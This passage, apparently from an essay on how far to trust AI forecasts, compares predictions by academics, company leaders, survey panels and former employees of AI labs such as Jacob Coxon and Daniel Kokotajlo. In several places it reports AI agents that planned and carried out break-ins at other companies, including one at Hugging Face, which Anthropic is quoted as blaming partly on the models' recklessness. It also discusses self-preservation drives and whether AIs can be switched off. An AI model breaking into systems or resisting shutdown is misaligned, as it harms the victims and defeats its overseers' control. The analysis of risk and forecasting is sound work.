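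In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made the narrower claim that autoregressive language models could not plan by themselves, though they could suggest plans for other software to check. Since 2022 they had been testing whether language models could plan, using puzzles in which a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The models did poorly, and even worse when the researchers replaced words such as "block" and "stack" with unrelated ones. The puzzle was logically the same, so the models had apparently been relying on familiar wording.

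That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. About a week later, Kambhampati's group published its tests of the model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set that needed longer plans. The group called this a "quantum improvement" but said it was still far from perfect.

Kambhampati replies to critics that reasoning models are a different kind of system because companies train them with feedback from programs that check the answers. This is partly fair, since he had always said that outside checking would help. But someone who heard only "language models can't plan" would have been badly prepared for 2026, when agents planned and carried out a break-in at another company. He still reasonably doubts that such models can guarantee that a plan is correct.

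### Amodei's 90%

Insiders make bold predictions too. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. His prediction was more specific than most of the academics' because it included a number and a date.

If Amodei's forecast covered all the world's programmers, its first part had failed by September 2025 and its second by March 2026. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true of many teams at Anthropic. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so he was right about the direction and perhaps nearly right about the timing at Anthropic. But he had not limited the forecast to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could have checked the figure.

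Hinton and Amodei made similar mistakes nine years apart. Each had a good idea of what the technology would be able to do but greatly overestimated how quickly other people would start using it. Amodei knew from his access what Claude could do for Anthropic's engineers, but he could not learn from it how quickly a bank or a hospital would change the way it writes software.

### Access or theory?

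Two of the most famous failed predictions by academics about AI came from people who were company insiders at the time. If lack of access caused these mistakes, the people with the most access should have made the fewest. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he talked about the table, published the formula and said that language models couldn't reason. His 2024 slides include Meta's language model, Llama 2, and the chatbots the company had built with it. Hinton was working at Google when he gave his advice about radiologists.

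LeCun had believed for years that intelligence has to be grounded in the physical world, and each of his failed predictions applied that belief to a new case. While still at Meta, he debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, on whether language models were a dead end. Both men worked for companies that build such models. The Decoder reports that Brown defended the models' potential, while LeCun argued that the way they make predictions was the basic problem.

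LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that over the previous year and a half he had "completely changed" his mind about how machines should learn from video, because a new group of algorithms worked better. But the old and new methods were both ways of building world models, so the change did not affect his doubts about text.

Marcus lacked access, which must have made his work harder, but the New York University tests show that researchers could still find out what GPT-3 got wrong. They could not find out how good the next model would be, and access would have helped most with that. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so its staff knew about seven months early of abilities that surprised outsiders. Such notice helps in forecasting the next year, but much less in forecasting the next decade.

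Bengio needed no special access to discover his mistake, since ChatGPT was free for anyone to use. He blames the mistake on motivated reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo made one of the most admired early forecasts of the chatbot era in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI.

These are a few famous people, and we remember them partly because their predictions were so striking. Their records are good evidence that inside access does not prevent serious mistakes. To find out whether academics in general forecast worse than company staff, researchers have to ask many people in both groups the same questions.

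## Surveys and forecasting tournaments of AI researchers

Researchers have asked large numbers of academics and company staff the same questions about AI, and the two groups usually give similar answers. Answers differ much more within each group than between them. Hinton and LeCun each have many colleagues who share their general outlook, though both hold a more extreme version of it than most.

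### Where Hinton and LeCun stand among their peers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. The survey was conducted in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. About 15% of the people contacted took part, including Bengio. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI risk.

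The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Answers about timing also depended on wording. Respondents thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. An official can conclude that most AI researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but their answers vary too much with wording to establish that the risk is 5%.

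The survey by Grace and colleagues also suggests that neither man's view is fringe. Asked about AI's long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, including 38% who gave at least 10%. The other 42% put the chance below 5%, which is closer to LeCun's view.

Hinton's 10% is further from the middle than it looks, because he was talking about the next ten years. Most versions of the survey's extinction question set no deadline, and the one that did allowed 100 years and still got a median of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, allows a closer comparison. It regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's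 answers from May and June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The question was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| Median expert's answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance of a milder disaster than the one in Hinton's estimate, over a period more than twice as long. Hinton is therefore much more worried than the median expert on this panel, and LeCun, with his "zero concerns", is much less worried.

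LeCun was in the majority on a different question, whether present methods will lead to human-level AI. A report by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, included a survey of 475 people. About two thirds were academics and a fifth worked for companies, according to the online post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

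That majority may still turn out to be right, because the prediction has no deadline. But some of the reasoning behind it is out of date. The report, which 24 researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025, lists trouble with long-term planning among the basic weaknesses of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI agents have since become much better at such planning. The survey question is also dated, because companies no longer rely on scaling alone.

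### Academics and company researchers

In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% for the risk of extinction. Severin Field's smaller survey allows a more detailed comparison. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

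| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

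Academics were slightly less inclined than industry researchers to call the risks overstated, but the gap of 0.3 points could be due to chance. Field's percentages for each occupation are consistent with 57 academics, 14 industry researchers and 8 safety researchers. With groups this small and answers this varied, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 0.7 points.

The safety researchers do differ from the other respondents, since chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.7 points even in so small a group. But Field recruited most of them through a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so their answers show what people who have chosen that career believe. A larger group recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

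The broadest comparison comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which divided 339 experts into computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists. The researchers compared each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance would produce about 20 if the groups had identical views. This is evidence against the popular idea that people in the industry expect much faster progress than everyone else.

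"Industry" in these surveys is a poor proxy for access to frontier models. Only 20 of the 76 industry members of LEAP worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and even there many staff never see an unreleased model. People at leading AI companies also seem less willing to answer, since they made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey of conference authors, where respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics. The surveys can therefore show that working at a company makes little difference to a researcher's opinions, but not whether reading the company's internal records does.

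Interviews suggest that academics and company researchers differ on one question, which is whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Twenty-five hand-picked people can't establish how common that scepticism is. But company staff have useful private knowledge about automated research, because they can see how much of their own work AI already does.

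### The "tool" and "agent" views

Employment explains little of the disagreement, so Field looked for beliefs held together by the same respondents. Those with what Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" view expected future AI systems to be tools without their own goals, and tended to think that people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. LeCun's account of the July agents, that they did what people had asked of them, fits the "tool" view, while Hinton's fits the "agent" view.

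These are tendencies, and many researchers hold some beliefs from each group. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably do so if they think the danger is real but that Hinton exaggerates it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Hinton's argument about why AI might take control is a version of it. Among academics, 70% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% of all respondents had heard of it, but 21% is the share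 who knew it at least fairly well.)

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a legislator should discount the opinions of sceptical professors who have never studied the argument they reject.

But the correlation doesn't show that knowledge causes concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject silly stop reading. The handful of safety researchers could also account for the whole result. They were about 9% of the sample, and their average on whether risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are) below everyone else's. Suppose they were also 2 standard deviations more familiar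 with the term, which is my guess at a plausible figure and not one that Field reports. Their presence alone would then produce a correlation of about

−(0.093 × 0.907 × 1.4 × 2) = −0.24

even if familiarity and worry were completely unrelated among all the other respondents.

One part of the study could have shown cause and effect, because Field's software randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI scientist; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a comparison article from *WIRED* that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either, since only 87 people got past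 this stage, about 22 for each reading, and a few minutes with one passage is very different from a year of study.

Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern but interpreted it more cautiously. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, while those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues write that thinking harder presumably improves a forecast, but that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them.

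### How the forecasts turned out

AI researchers have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, three years after the survey.

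In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament that compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Of the four about AI, three were about benchmark scores and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

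| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, these probabilities would give Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists more so. The specialists' better forecasts on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from new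 technology, which happened to be more accurate for AI.

In the tournament, people who forecast the near future well were no more and no less worried about human extinction than people who forecast it badly, so the results gave officials no way to choose between Hinton and LeCun. Extended discussion hasn't resolved the disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

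LEAP's forecasts are much newer, but some are also already out of date. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median forecast was also that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. In September 2026 the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier.

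The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Participants were asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

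Panel members have since raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040. But in the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. People who have repeatedly underestimated progress over the next year may also be underestimating it over the next 25, though robotics, regulation or the supply of chips could still slow it.

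Company leaders have forecast AI progress more accurately than AI experts have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders a little too fast. "A little" understates the leaders' error, because what they expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd also has a stake in this conclusion, having argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Still, this is the best evidence so far that outsiders' lack of access makes their forecasts worse. It isn't conclusive, because people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to found an AI company.

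Some comparisons between the panel and the company leaders are less exact than they look. In 2025 the average expert gave 23% to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that respondents were choosing which of three scenarios would best match reality, so 23% was not the probability of that scenario coming true. The commenter also suspected that respondents were really forecasting what the panel would say in 2030.

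### What a headcount can settle

Surveys are a good way to test claims about what experts believe. They show that it is false to say either that no serious scientist fears an AI catastrophe or that the field agrees one is likely. They can also show that academics do not hold a distinct set of views as a group.

Surveys and tournaments are much worse at showing who is right. In FRI's tournament, the median of the whole group's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's mistakes cancelled out others'. That works only when people err in different directions. On the AI questions, almost everyone erred in the same direction, so adding more forecasters like them would not have helped.

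A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large survey. If n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is worth as much as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, so the values here are only illustrations:

| Correlation between errors | Field's 111 respondents are worth | AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents are worth |
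|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 53 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is only 0.1, making a survey 25 times as large adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. AI researchers' errors could easily be at least that correlated, since they take the same courses, read the same papers and saw the same models fail at the same tasks.

The best-known experts overlap even more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its co-authors. An official who hears the same warning from all four should not count it as four separate findings, or as proof that insiders have independently confirmed the professors' suspicions. Seven of the paper's co-authors, including Hinton and Bengio, also wrote a 2024 article in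 *Science* on extreme AI risks with Jan Brauner, who helped run the AI Impacts survey.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on reducing AI risk, helped fund both the AI Impacts survey and LEAP. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement LeCun suspects of pushing an agenda, made up 28% of LEAP's respondents, compared with 14% of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight, the overall results barely changed. That check addresses one shared influence, but reweighting cannot correct a mistake that the whole field makes. An official who already has these surveys would probably learn more from ten security engineers or arms control specialists than from another thousand machine-learning researchers.

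## Testimony from former employees of AI companies

Surveys can compare academics with company researchers, but they cannot show what someone learns by working with an unreleased model. People who have just left an AI company can describe some of it. They have seen systems and heard conversations that professors have not, and they no longer depend on the company for a salary. Both advantages are smaller than they look. Their knowledge of the models goes out of date within months, and a contract may forbid them from sharing their evidence. Many also keep shares or start projects that could gain from their warnings.

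### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious, according to CTV News. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. That work would have taught him more about how fast models were improving than about how well anyone could control them.

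Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible as themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that he also predicted "superhuman systems" able to "hack anything" would arrive soon.

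Senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believed. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

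By 13 September Coxon's announcement had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, made a similar complaint when he left in May 2024 and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so seniority does not explain the difference. Lichtenberg points to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by then. The article also cites what economists call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so an official cannot judge from the number of views whether Coxon is right.

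### What Coxon could observe

| Coxon's claim | Could he observe it? | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Yes, for the people he talked to | An anonymous staff survey |
| Leaders are more frightened in private than in public | Yes, for conversations he heard | Other people who were present, internal messages |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | In part, since it is also a judgement | Company records, and an agreed standard of care |
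| Superhuman systems will arrive soon | Only the recent trend | The next few models |
| AI could cause human extinction | No | Theory, security research, biology and political science, none of which can settle it yet |

Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believed. According to The Bhutanese, he discussed his decision to leave with "many" of them beforehand and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. They were probably not a random sample, because people choose whom they tell about a plan to resign. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton then described their own views firsthand, which adds three pieces of evidence about whether Anthropic's safety researchers are sincerely afraid.

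Their agreement is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. The four men worked at the same company, saw many of the same results and could discuss them with one another, so Goldman's warning about counting followers applies.

Coxon's main claim is also weaker than it sounds, because even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% believes that AI "could" kill everyone. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5% among both academics and industry researchers, though without the 2030 deadline. Marks's remark about seniority at Anthropic is more informative because an outsider would not have guessed it. The company could test it with an anonymous staff poll.

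The charge of irresponsibility is harder to assess. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So his complaint was that Anthropic had joined the race, which was already public knowledge, and he had not seen it break its own rules. Many people who shared his announcement probably never saw that admission.

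David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a narrower charge when he quit a few weeks later. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers. Robinson's testimony is more useful to a legislator than another estimate of the chance of extinction, because an auditor with access to the company's records could find out how many safeguards it had to keep a single error from causing an accident.

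### Replies from outside the companies

The security experts interviewed in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were calmer than Coxon but did not refute him. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents" and that better security might be the most attainable place to start. He would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, saying that 10,000 motivated agents working together would eventually "figure out a way". Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in treating AI risk as a security problem.

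Anthropic's account has moved closer to Coxon's. In July, it blamed its models' break-ins mainly on mistakes people made in setting up the tests. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it said that those mistakes had made the break-ins possible, but that biased reasoning and recklessness had led the models to carry them out.

Forlini, not LeCun, brought up Coxon in her article on LeCun's views. LeCun told Forlini that effective altruists at AI companies in general suffered from "paranoia" that led to poor decisions, and he called Amodei "deluded". He gave no evidence that this diagnosis fits Coxon. He also implicitly conceded Coxon's main factual claim, because someone who is deluded about a danger sincerely believes in it.

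Michael Jordan is more suspicious of their motives. He told Cerf that the companies were trying to attract attention and wanted an excuse to give shareholders when they missed their targets. But LeCun called the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Two of the best-known academic sceptics disagree about whether the insiders mean what they say. Coxon and his colleagues are better witnesses of this, since neither Jordan nor LeCun has recently worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

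In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to the industry, tries to narrow Hubinger's claim. He thinks it is really about agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run unsupervised for days. He argues that companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of projected revenue. Doing so might prevent a repeat of the summer's break-ins. But Hubinger wrote about aligning superintelligence, which is a broader worry. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, and this theoretical view is as hard to check as Hubinger's 10% figure.

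### What they still own

Jordan also said that people who resign claim to be giving up money when "they already have their stock options". This is partly true of Coxon, who still holds shares in OpenAI. But he left Anthropic without any shares in the company, which was reportedly hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before their shares become theirs to keep.

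Coxon's shares probably make his warning more credible, because a forced slowdown would likely reduce their value. Some critics think frightening claims instead raise AI companies' valuations by making their products look powerful. If they are right, he could still profit, though he would have profited more by staying another two months.

Other former employees have new interests that are easier to identify. Leike joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, within weeks of criticising OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had complained about its security. He has both a grievance and an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. Any of them may be telling the truth, but an official should still ask each what they own, who pays them now and how they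 left.

### How fast inside knowledge ages

Former employees know more than the public about a company's models only until the company releases what they saw. If public models trail internal ones by three to six months, a guess from the forum post on model access, that advantage disappears within half a year. According to 董静, Bengio responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that company scientists often notice risks months before the public can use a model, which fits this estimate. Early access is therefore a good reason to listen to researchers in the week they resign, but a much weaker one a year later.

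After that, former employees fall behind the companies as fast as other outsiders do. The table shows roughly how far the best public models have advanced since each person left. It assumes that the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 a year from then until the end of November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage both worked on policy and forecasting at OpenAI.

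| Person | Company | Left | Points of progress since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google | May 2023 | 38 |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 33 |
| Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | 29 |
| Coxon | OpenAI | About May 2026 | 7 |
| Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | 3 |

For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Brundage have each missed more progress than that.

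Even Coxon's knowledge had gaps when he resigned. He told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped spur him to speak out, but OpenAI's agents carried it out in July, about two months after he had moved to Anthropic. He was in much the same position as Hinton on that incident, relying on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed.

A former employee's knowledge of how a company works stays useful for longer. Someone who knows who can delay a launch, and what happened the last time anyone tried, can help an investigator until the company reorganises. Evidence about a past event does not go out of date.

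### What a contract can forbid

A confidentiality agreement can keep a former employee from revealing the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement can keep them from criticising the company, even when the criticism uses only public information.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company released former employees from the agreements and let them keep their shares. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained similar terms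 and said anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

These terms distorted the evidence the public received. A frightened former employee and a contented one would both have said nothing bad about OpenAI, so their silence was no reason to think all was well.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments. Laws that protect whistleblowers did not help much, because they mostly cover illegal acts and few laws regulated AI. They asked companies to make four commitments:

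- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against anyone who reveals confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. The employees had the knowledge, but six of them were anonymous, and the scientists' fame probably brought the letter more attention than the employees would have got alone.

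The fourth request was the most ambitious, and it matters most for evidence because former employees normally remain bound by confidentiality even without a non-disparagement agreement. Companies need confidentiality to protect real trade secrets, but it prevents a former employee who says a test result frightened them from showing anyone the result. Their public testimony therefore tends towards opinions and general impressions, which are the hardest for a listener to check. Axios complained that the warnings from Anthropic's staff were "impossible to validate or appraise", and confidentiality may be part of the reason.

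SB 53, a Californian law signed in September 2025, protected employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage safety risks. That might exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon, and the law did not protect anyone who takes confidential information straight to the public. Legislators can partly get round this problem by asking former employees which records to request from the company. The New York City Council could have tried this when it invited Coxon to a hearing with representatives of AI companies on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

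Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 shows that employees can also keep quiet when no special contract requires it. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He wanted to speak freely, not to expose anything, and a loyal employee might weigh their words even if no lawyer had asked them to.

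### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo has one of the best forecasting records of any former employee, and he made his most admired predictions before he had inside access. In August 2021, while working for a non-profit, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. A year later he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

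| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn large models into chatbots, and by 2023 the hype is enormous | 2021 | Right |
| By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2021 | Roughly right: GPT-4 cost more than $100 million |
| The hype begins to fade in 2024 | 2021 | Wrong |
| In 2025 AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | 2021 | Too cautious: Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
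| The age of AI assistants begins in 2026 | 2021 | Right, or slightly late |
| AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 2025 | Too fast: GPT-5 scored 74.9% that August |
| AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 | 2025 | Open |

We cannot calculate a Brier score for the 2021 forecasts, because Kokotajlo wrote a story without probabilities. Some of his predictions were vague enough to be easy to satisfy. But he made them more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when Bengio still assumed that the field was much less advanced. He overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others, while the surveyed researchers mostly expected too little.

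There is no sign that his time at OpenAI made him a better forecaster. He correctly predicted the chatbot boom from outside the company, and a year after leaving he overestimated how well AI would do on a coding test. Two forecasts are too few to prove much, but they do show that an outsider who studies public trends carefully can foresee a lot.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2027. Readers will learn little about his skill from this forecast, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs. By late 2025 he was saying that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and his estimate was around 2030.

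The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, then sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even the author who expected it soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecasts is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Kokotajlo can no longer observe this himself, so his current forecast, like Hinton's, depends on what companies disclose.

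They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast has a probability and a date, so people will soon be able to score it. An author who says 65% will get a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.12 if it happens and 0.42 if it does not. Even a good score would not show that Kokotajlo is right about extinction, since accurate short-term forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament agreed with each other about extinction no more than anyone else did.

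### Leaving, auditing or staying

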